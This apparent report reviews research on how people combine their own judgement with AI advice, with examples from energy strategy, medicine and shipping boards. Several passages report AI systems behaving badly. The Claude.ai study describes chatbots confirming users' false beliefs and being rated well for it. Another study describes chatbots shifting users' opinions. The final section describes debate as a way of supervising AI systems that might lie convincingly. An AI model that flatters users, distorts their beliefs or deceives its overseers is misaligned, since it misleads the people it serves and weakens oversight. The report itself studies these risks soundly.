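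The estimate draws on three sources: the prior, which is what anyone would assume before looking at the evidence; the person's own evidence; and the AI's advice. A source's precision is one divided by the variance of its errors, so more reliable sources have higher precision. The three precisions are t0, tH and tA, respectively. When the sources err independently, the best estimate weights each by its precision, and the expected loss is one divided by the total precision. That is 1/(t0 + tH) for the person alone and 1/(t0 + tA) for the AI alone.

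The person and the AI have often read some of the same material. The overlap, k, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. For example, if all the evidence comes in equally informative reports, with 100 reports to each unit of precision, then a person with tH = 1 has read 100 reports and an AI with tA = 3 has read 300. If the person has also read 75 of the AI's 300 reports, then k = 75/300 = 0.25.

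Amin and colleagues assume that the person doesn't notice the overlap and treats the AI's advice as independent evidence. Writing T for t0 + tH + tA, the person's expected loss is then

1/T + 2k·tA/T²

The first term is what the loss would be if the sources were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The person gives their own evidence a weight of tH/T and the AI's advice a weight of tA/T. Any error in the shared reports enters through both, so the two copies reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. The penalty is twice the product of the two weights, multiplied by the covariance of the two sources' errors. That covariance is k/tH, so the penalty is 2k·tA/T².

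Comparing the formulas gives two thresholds. The first concerns augmentation. If less than half of the AI's information is already familiar, its advice always helps the person. If more than half is, the advice helps only when

tA > (2k − 1)(t0 + tH)

A weaker AI makes the person's decision worse. With t0 = tH = 1 and k = 0.6, for example, the AI needs a precision above 0.4 to avoid this. An AI with a precision of 0.2 would raise the person's loss from 0.5 to 0.504, because the harm from counting the familiar part twice outweighs the little it adds.

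The second threshold concerns automation. The AI alone does better than the person who uses it when

tA > [tH − 2k·t0 + √((tH − 2k·t0)² + 8k·tH·(t0 + tH))] / 4k

Synergy is possible only between the two thresholds. As overlap grows, this range narrows from both ends and eventually disappears. When t0 = tH, it disappears above k = 0.75.

The table sets t0 = tH = 1 and k = 0.25. A person deciding alone has an expected loss of 0.5 in every row. The last column is for someone who allows perfectly for the overlap.

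| AI's precision (tA) | AI alone | Person treating the advice as independent | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.3125 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.200 |

The pair beats the AI alone at a precision of 2 but loses to it at 3, with the crossover at about 2.56. Even at 3, an ideal user of the advice would do slightly better than the AI. Throughout the table, the pair does far better than the person alone and keeps improving as the AI does, so someone who measured only augmentation would see nothing wrong. The meta-analyses found much the same combination of doing better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone.

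At a precision of 4, the AI has read 400 reports, including all 100 of the person's. The person knows nothing that the AI doesn't, so the ideal user accepts its answer.

Even the last column assumes that the person and the AI exchange only conclusions. At a precision of 3, the person still has 25 reports that the AI hasn't read. If the person gave the AI those reports instead of adjusting its answer, the AI's precision would rise to 3.25 and the loss would fall to 1/4.25, or about 0.235, which is better than any other figure in that row. An official who knows something undocumented about a coal town may therefore help more by telling the system early than by editing its recommendation later. But some knowledge is hard to put into words, and the official may not know which parts of it the system lacks.

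Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI systems improve. If a system keeps drawing on the same sources, familiar and unfamiliar reports arrive in about the same proportion. The overlap changes when the system gets a new kind of source or people change what they look at. So in this model, as AI improves, the pair eventually does worse than the AI alone unless people get better at using the advice.

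### Do people really count evidence twice?

Many of the same researchers then compared a version of the model with real behaviour in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, said how confident they were, and then saw an answer from one of two language models. Their overall accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. People working with GPT-4o, the stronger model, scored 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. People working with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to show which did better.

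This fits the predicted pattern, in which people fall behind a strong AI but not a weak one, though the cause was different. Only about 7% of GPT-4o's information and 13% of Llama's overlapped with what people already had, so there was little to count twice. The larger problem was that people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they switched to its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that switched 92% of the time and reached 87.7%, nearly as good as GPT-4o alone.

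A similar rule for Llama did 1.4 points worse than the real participants. The rule was based only on how confident the person was and how often the AI got that question right, whereas the participants could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which seems to have helped them catch some errors. Both models date from 2024, and people may catch fewer errors from a system that is right more often and more persuasive when it is wrong.

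Overlap also depends on the subject. Kong and colleagues put it at about 20% for mathematics, 4% for physics and close to zero for moral reasoning. Forecasting, which is closer to strategy than exam questions are, may be much worse. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with GPT-5's on questions about future events. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. A cautious rule for combining the forecasts did not measurably improve on the human ones after statistical correction. For predictions of the results of social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22 and combining the predictions helped slightly.

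Telling GPT-5 to argue against the obvious answer cut the forecasting correlation to about 0.5, but this too brought almost no gain. Byun and Wilder's mathematics may explain why. Someone who knows exactly how good the AI is can benefit from any new information it has. Someone who doesn't know this can be sure of benefiting if the AI's errors tend to run in the opposite direction to their own. If the errors run in the same direction, that person can safely rely on the AI only when it is good enough, and they are weak enough, to make up for the shared mistakes. An energy ministry that chooses a strategy once in 25 years has no record of how well its AI system chooses strategies.

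### No rule for settling disagreements is safe

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no fixed rule for combining a person's view with the AI's, such as averaging the two or following the more confident one, is safe in general, even if both judge their own confidence perfectly. People therefore can't rely on such a rule to spare them the difficult judgement about when to overrule the AI.

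The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions to which each adviser gives a probability. Each adviser is calibrated, so that, for example, the answer is "yes" in 70% of the cases to which they give a 70% chance. A rule turns these probabilities into a final answer, and it is reliable if it is never less accurate overall than the least accurate adviser, whatever the situation. According to the theorem, every reliable rule always follows the same adviser, except where another adviser is completely certain. Any rule that combines the advisers' views more than this is less accurate overall than every adviser in some situations.

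The invented example below shows how. A person and an AI system have each forecast whether 150 energy projects would run over budget.

| Projects | Person's forecast | AI's forecast | Over budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| 30 | 30% | 60% | Yes |
| 70 | 30% | 30% | No |
| 20 | 60% | 60% | No |

Both forecasters are calibrated. The person gave 50 projects a 60% chance of going over budget, and 30 of them did. The person gave the other 100 a 30% chance, and 30 of those did too. The AI's totals are the same. If each treats anything over 50% as a "yes", each is right on 100 of the 150 projects. But when they disagree, the more confident one is always wrong. That is the one who said 30%, which means being 70% sure of a "no", while the other is only 60% sure of a "yes". Following the more confident forecaster therefore gets only 70 projects right. Averaging does no better, because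 the average of 60% and 30% is 45%, which still means "no".

An adviser can be well calibrated across all cases and still be miscalibrated in the cases where someone else disagrees. The AI's 30% forecasts are accurate as a group but wrong every time the person says 60%. Projects here go over budget exactly when the two disagree, so a ministry with records of both sets of forecasts and the results could learn this pattern and get all 150 right. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful combinations need either such a joint record or advisers whose errors are independent. A ministry could build up the record for construction projects, but hardly for 25-year strategies.

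The exception for certainty leaves one safe arrangement, in which one party normally decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. For example, an AI system's decisions could stand unless an official is certain that one is wrong. Being 95% sure is not enough, and the guarantee fails if the official is sometimes certain but mistaken.

The theorem covers only rules that use the probabilities alone, and it shows that each will fail somewhere, not that it will usually fail. A person who reads the AI's reasoning or examines the patient is using more information. The doctors who chose their overrides well in the X-ray study do not contradict the theorem.

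### The need for an agreed measure

All these findings rest on the assumption that everyone agrees what a good decision is. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes this explicit by defining complementarity, another name for synergy, as the person and AI together having a smaller error, measured against the true answers, than either has alone. An exam has an answer key and a stock manager can count the profit, but a strategic decision has no comparable measure.

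Suppose an AI system recommends the cheapest reliable energy mix, and the minister replaces it with one that costs 4% more and halves gas imports. Someone judging only cost and reliability would call this a mistake, but it is the correct choice if the country would gladly pay 4% more to be less exposed to a supplier's threats. The minister and the system could agree on every forecast and still choose differently, so nobody could determine from a meta-analysis which choice was better.

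A small change to Amin and colleagues' example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the unknown quantity is the amount of gas the country should import, given everything it cares about. The system's advice is consistently too high by an amount b because it considers only cost, while the minister's own evidence is unbiased. At a precision of 3, the system working alone gives its advice a weight of 3/4, and the minister gives it 3/5. The bias therefore adds about 0.56b² to the system's loss but only 0.36b² to the minister's. Once b exceeds about 0.22, less than half the system's typical error, the minister with AI does better than the AI alone, even though the minister still counts evidence twice.

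A person who forecasts less accurately than the AI can still improve its decision if they better understand what the decision is for. By the same reasoning, a minister whose judgement favours a particular region or industry is less likely to improve it.

Some parts of an energy strategy depend on numbers that will eventually be known, such as demand, construction costs and fuel prices. On those questions, the experiments give people good reason not to overrule a stronger forecaster without specific grounds.

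## Why do people accept AI advice that is wrong?

People may accept wrong AI advice because they don't notice good reasons to overrule it, or they may notice those reasons and follow the advice anyway. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a pilot shows automation bias by shutting down an engine in response to a fire warning despite seeing that every other instrument reads normal.

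A pilot who relies on the warning system may also do nothing when the engine is on fire but no warning sounds. Researchers call this an error of omission, and they call acting on a false warning an error of commission.

### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

People often confuse automation bias with complacency, which is failing to check, and with anchoring, which is being drawn towards the first answer seen. Suppose an AI system gives an energy committee a strategy paper that forecasts the country will need 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2050 and recommends new gas terminals to supply it. An annex contains a letter from the grid operator, who has good reasons to expect only 300.

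- If the committee is complacent, nobody opens the annex, because the system's previous papers were sound.
- If it shows automation bias, the members read the letter and find nothing wrong with it, but still adopt 400 because they assume the system must have taken the letter into account.
- If it is anchored, the members reject 400 and settle on 370, although they would have settled on 320 if they had read the letter first.

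Requiring somebody to read every annex would deal with the complacency but do little about the other two, since those members had already read the letter.

Complacency and automation bias may both result from how people divide their attention, according to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably.

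Researchers can measure how far advice moves someone by dividing the change in that person's estimate by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A committee member who started at 300, received advice of 400 and finished at 370 scores 0.7. A high score can be appropriate, because good advice should move people. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats about 0.5 as reasonable when the advice is independent of the person's own estimate, and reports that people typically score only about 0.3.

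In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one, and accuracy improved overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Some of those experts might have changed their minds after two weeks even without the advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the errors larger.

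The damage can be much greater when the advice is often wrong and people have learned to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones, and the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

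### Doctors and a failing AI system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), a trial in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested whether doctors would notice a system getting worse. The researchers recruited 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in steps.

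| Heart sounds | AI's accuracy | Doctors' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 11 to 20 | 60% | Higher than the AI's, lower than doctors unaided |
| 21 to 30 | 50% | Higher than the AI's, lower than doctors unaided |
| 31 to 40 | 0% | 58.3%, also lower than doctors unaided |

The AI's advice was wrong on all of the last ten sounds, so doctors could be right only by disagreeing with it. Their score of 58.3% therefore means they followed the AI about 42% of the time. They had an extra clue, because the picture of the sound on the screen no longer matched the recording. A doctor who had worked out that the advice was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer each time.

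Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed a change. A fall from 90% to 60% is hard to detect over only ten sounds. The doctors also weren't told which answers were right, though doctors in a clinic seldom find out straight away either.

Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the sound. The other half had to record their own answer first and could then revise it, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues expected answering first to help, but on the last ten sounds the doctors who did so scored 52.1%, while those who saw the AI's verdict first scored 64.6%. The gap was little more than one sound in ten and could be due to chance, since each group had 24 people and scores varied widely. The groups did not differ reliably over the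 whole trial, so the result is better evidence that answering first failed to help than that it did harm.

It also conflicts with other work. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The evidence on cognitive forcing as a remedy goes well beyond these two studies.

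Loss of confidence may explain why an independent answer was not enough in the heart-sound trial. Among doctors who answered first, unaided accuracy held steady as the AI got worse, but confidence in those unaided answers fell, and it fell sooner than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% led doctors to question themselves when they should have questioned the system. A committee member who disagrees with an AI system known for excellent forecasts could easily do the same.

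### Cognitive surrender

A language model can give fluent reasons for its answer, unlike a system that gives a doctor only a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal". In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person adopts such an answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces their own reasoning. They distinguish this from deliberately handing over a limited task, as people do with a calculator.

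Three experiments, with 1,372 people in all, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. They didn't know that it gave the right answer to some puzzles and confidently gave the tempting wrong one to others.

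In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall measurably as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

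In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with no limit did, but those who resisted were less likely to find the right answer by themselves. In the third, some people earned a small payment for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, it is unclear which made the difference.

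Following the chatbot can be reasonable. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026), a news report on the experiments, notes that Shaw and Nave call surrender "not inherently irrational", since a system could be better than the person using it. Their chatbot was wrong about half the time by design, but someone who has found chatbots reliable on similar puzzles has a fair reason to expect a right answer, and checking takes time.

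### What people ask of Claude

People also ask AI systems what to value and what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful forms of this in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, Claude models classified the conversations, and the researchers read summaries of groups of conversations.

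Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each of these:

- Reality distortion, as when the AI confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them.
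- Value judgement distortion, as when a user lets the AI decide who is right in a quarrel.
- Action distortion, as when a user sends a partner messages that the AI wrote word for word.

Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common type, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software.

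The study also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a decision a month later is unlikely to tell the chatbot.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Training a system to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse. In testing, one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training neither clearly encouraged disempowering answers nor reliably discouraged them.

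In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not explain the increase. More vulnerable people might have started leaving ratings, for instance, or users might have grown more comfortable asking for personal advice.

These conversations mostly had little to do with government, but they show a form of dependence that the puzzles and heart sounds could not. In most of the flagged conversations about values, people asked for a verdict and accepted it. They seldom became dependent by failing to check an answer. A minister might likewise ask an AI for a verdict on whether the country should pay higher bills to import less gas. Asking once would count as mild at most on the study's scale, which reserves "severe" for people who systematically hand over their moral judgement. A minister who asked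 the AI about every major choice would be closer to the severe end, even if every answer were sensible.

### When people give AI too little weight

Some experts make the opposite mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Their working paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, became a standard reference, and they kept that conclusion when they revised it in August 2026.

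In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it. The AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the predictions were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain.

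The radiologists moved too little towards the AI's prediction, and they treated it as independent evidence although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that the first mistake alone could not have made the advice harmful, because moving part of the way towards better information is still an improvement. The second mistake can do harm, as in Amin and colleagues' model of double counting. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

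Later studies, including Kong and colleagues' quiz experiment, have found similar reluctance. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that detected all 100 cases of a dangerously narrowed heart valve in a set of 200 scans. Five cardiologists did not diagnose the condition more often with its help, but they agreed with one another more and were better at referring patients for further tests.

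People can also ignore AI advice by not using the tool that provides it. Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) reports on a large British trial in which family doctors found more heart disease when they used an AI stethoscope as intended. Many did not use it consistently, and heart failure diagnoses did not rise significantly overall.

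*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, links accepting wrong advice to a belief that the AI system is superior. It links rejecting correct advice to confidence in one's own ability or a dislike of algorithms.

### Which mistake is more common when the AI is usually right?

When a system is usually right, people have few chances to accept bad advice and many to reject good advice. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 pieces of advice if people accepted 79.8% of wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of right ones, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

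| How often the AI is right | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 399 | 37 |
| 80% | 160 | 58 |
| 95% | 40 | 69 |
| 99% | 8 | 72 |

At these rates, rejecting good advice becomes more common than accepting bad advice once the AI is right about 92% of the time. Rejecting good advice was also common at the start of the heart-sound trial, when the AI was wrong on 10% of sounds and the doctors were wrong on 18.5%. Even if the doctors accepted all of the AI's mistakes, nearly half of their own errors must have come from rejecting correct advice.

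In practice, the rates at which people accept wrong answers and reject right ones would change as they got to know the system. If they came to accept every wrong answer and reject only 0.5% of the right ones, then out of 1,000 answers from a system that was right 99% of the time, they would accept ten wrong ones and reject about five right ones. So with a reliable system, rejecting good advice should be the more common mistake, unless people have almost stopped disagreeing with it.

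Accepting bad advice is the less common mistake, but it may do more harm than rejecting good advice. Rejecting a good forecast of next winter's demand might waste some fuel, while accepting one bad strategy could commit a country to the wrong power stations for decades. People can also miss a drop in a system's accuracy because its past record was good. The doctors in the heart-sound trial had been told the system was 96% accurate, and most did not notice when its accuracy fell to zero.

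Some institutions decide in advance whether they would rather risk people following a machine that is wrong or overriding one that is right. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes the launch of F/A-18 fighters from American aircraft carriers. The navy tells pilots to watch closely but keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the right angle and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. This rule is sensible for a manoeuvre that crews repeat often and whose failures are obvious, but a national energy strategy meets neither condition.

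### Strategy has no answer key

We can't infer much from the percentages in these experiments about how often a cabinet would accept a bad strategy from an AI system. The participants mostly worked alone on short questions. A cabinet can take months, consult rival experts and argue, which may help it catch more mistakes. But the people who rejected more wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's third experiment were paid for accuracy and learned immediately whether they were right, while a cabinet choosing a 25-year strategy will wait years to find out.

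The experiments' findings about how people react to advice are more likely than the percentages to apply to officials' work. An official could gain confidence from a well-written AI paper whether or not it is right, doubt a sound judgement because a respected system disagrees, or leave a mistake alone because correcting it means redoing the analysis. These reactions can occur even when nobody knows the right answer, although the experiments needed known answers to show that the reactions did harm.

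Even the radiology experiment had no perfect answer key, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues defined the right answer as the combined opinion of five senior specialists. A government could use a similar panel to judge a demand forecast. But if it asked a panel how much the country should pay for energy independence, it would only replace the AI system's values with the panel's.

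On questions like that, advice can mislead a committee by moving it away from what its members would want on reflection. Researchers can measure this movement without knowing the right answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot. Both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions shifted towards those the chatbot suggested.

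A ministry could try something similar by giving half of a committee an AI-written paper in favour of gas terminals and the other half an equally well-argued paper in favour of offshore wind. If each half backed the paper it read, the choice of paper would have determined the strategy. If both halves reached the same conclusion, at least one would have resisted its paper. The ministry would learn how much the committee members' own views had counted, but not which strategy was better.

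## Which tools and routines keep a reviewer's judgement independent?

A ministry that gives its committee opposing papers can find out how easily the members are swayed, but it still needs ways to help them think for themselves. Suppose the shipping company's board has one day to judge a 200-page strategy in which an AI system recommends buying twelve ships that run on ammonia and using them for 25 years. Reading it once, at 30 pages an hour, would take six hours and 40 minutes. In an eight-hour day, the members would have 80 minutes left to think, and everything they had read would have come from the system.

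Researchers have tested many remedies, but mostly for whether they prevent mistakes, not for whether they keep people's own aims in the decision.

### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, reports that in early experiments with AI advice, designs that withheld information or made people first commit to an answer reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But Ghosh and colleagues note that people often found the most effective designs frustrating.

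Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three cognitive forcing designs tested reduced the AI's influence, and they failed especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* likewise notes that people who enjoy such thinking benefit more from cognitive forcing. Answering first also failed to help in the heart-sound trial.

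*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after writing their own answers. The 70 American doctors worked through up to six cases based on real patients. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, those who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better. Answering first took about a minute longer per case. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference was a minute and a half and statistically reliable.

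This test of independence was flawed because the doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told the system to analyse the case on its own before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis leaned towards what the doctor had written. A board can avoid this by withholding its members' opinions until the system has given its own. Facts may need different treatment, because the system's advice in Amin and colleagues' model improves if members share early what only they know.

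Answering before seeing the AI's analysis also leaves a record of the reviewer's own judgement. Everett and colleagues used this record to count how doctors' answers changed after they consulted the AI. Their diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12. The same count wasn't possible for doctors who saw the AI's analysis first, because they had no earlier answers to compare.

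### Questions, delays and warnings

A 200-page strategy contains a chain of choices, so a reviewer needs to question its approach as well as its conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts meant to help people do this. In their study, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained an error. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan's steps, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompt.

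People prompted to examine assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those prompted to ask "what if" missed the most. But the assumptions group did not reliably beat the group with no prompt, and in an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, its feedback was less accurate than the unprompted group's. People rated the combined prompts as the most helpful, although combining them brought no extra benefit. A company that chose its review software by staff preference could therefore easily pick the wrong design.

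Software can also delay its answer or show it only on request. A delay gives people time to think but doesn't make them use it. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure made pathologists' mistakes larger, so extra time may at least make mistakes smaller.

Other designs change the advice itself. In an experiment on emergency calls, reported in MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, a biased AI system strongly influenced people when it told them what to do, such as call the police, but they kept their original judgement when it only flagged a risk of violence. A system can also stay silent when it is unsure, an approach called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, a 2025 paper, reports that this approach reduced harm overall but led clinicians to miss more cases.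 For the board, silence would be a poor choice, because the sections the system is least sure about are those the members most need to discuss.

A warning is the least demanding form of friction, since it takes only seconds to read. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical context in which telling people about AI errors and biases made them less likely to pick up the AI's bias themselves. However, a warning doesn't identify which page is wrong.

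### Explanations, outside evidence and smaller parts

Explanations can make people accept more advice, including wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. This may be why explanations helped in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, which asked people to find the shortest path through a network or correct a short text. People can easily add up the length of a suggested path, for example. In both tasks, partial explanations, which left people some work to do, were better than none but worse than full ones.

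A director can check some parts of a strategy in minutes, such as whether twelve ships at the quoted price fit the budget. But an explanation of why ammonia will be cheap in 2045 may be as hard to check as the forecast itself, and reading it takes time.

Sources seem to protect a reviewer's judgement better than explanations do. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a study in which explanations increased people's reliance on a chatbot, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. But sources that the system picked are not independent of it, because it may have left out sources that contradict its answer. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists improved when they saw a patient history that the AI lacked. The board could similarly spend an hour phoning port managers and customers whose views are not in the strategy.

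Splitting the task makes each check smaller. *AI Watchdog* reports that people were better at verifying and steering an AI's data analysis when the software broke it into goals and assumptions they could edit. A director could, for example, raise the assumed price of ammonia by a third and see whether the strategy still recommends the ships. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses also provide tentative evidence that people and AI do better when they divide the work. The danger is that each part may look sound when the whole is not. If the finance chapter assumed booming trade and the fuel chapter assumed a slump, two directors who each read only one chapter might both approve without noticing the contradiction.

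### Why learning from results is so hard for strategy

Another remedy is to tell people afterwards whether they and the AI were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, people did 30 tasks in one session with no practice and were never told the right answers. Only ten studies included conditions with this feedback.

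The table gives the estimated synergy (Hedges' g, negative for a loss), with 95% credible intervals.

| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Where the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from results how far to trust them. For instance, if a system bases its fuel price forecasts on shipyard orders, people need to see the actual prices later to find out whether shipyard orders are a good guide.

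The evidence is tentative, because the figure for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. No study tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The result is still a good reason to doubt that people are as poor at using AI as the average experiment suggests.

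It is less comforting for a board. Berger and colleagues point out that feedback teaches people little when it is late or noisy, and feedback on strategy is both. The ammonia ships might lose money because of a war that nobody could have predicted, and the directors will never see how the company would have done with ordinary ships. A board also makes too few strategic decisions to judge an adviser by. Telling an adviser who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% takes about 40 decisions by the usual statistical standards, which would take 200 years for a company that adopts a new strategy every five years.

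The company can score the system's short-range forecasts, such as next quarter's fuel prices, but a system that makes those well may still be bad at predicting conditions in 2045. It could also test the system on past decisions with known results, though the system may have already read about them.

### Two AI systems and a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which answer is right. The three hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who could not find a flaw alone might recognise it once the opposing system pointed it out.

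Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser assigned to argue for an answer that is wrong about half the time. This is a weak baseline, since a company would not knowingly keep such an unreliable adviser. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story they could not read in full. Debate helped when people argued but not when AI systems did, partly because the AI systems quoted much less useful evidence from the story. Two later experiments with newer models had better results.

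| Experiment | Debaters | Judges' accuracy after a debate | Judges' accuracy after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 57.6% | 48.8% |

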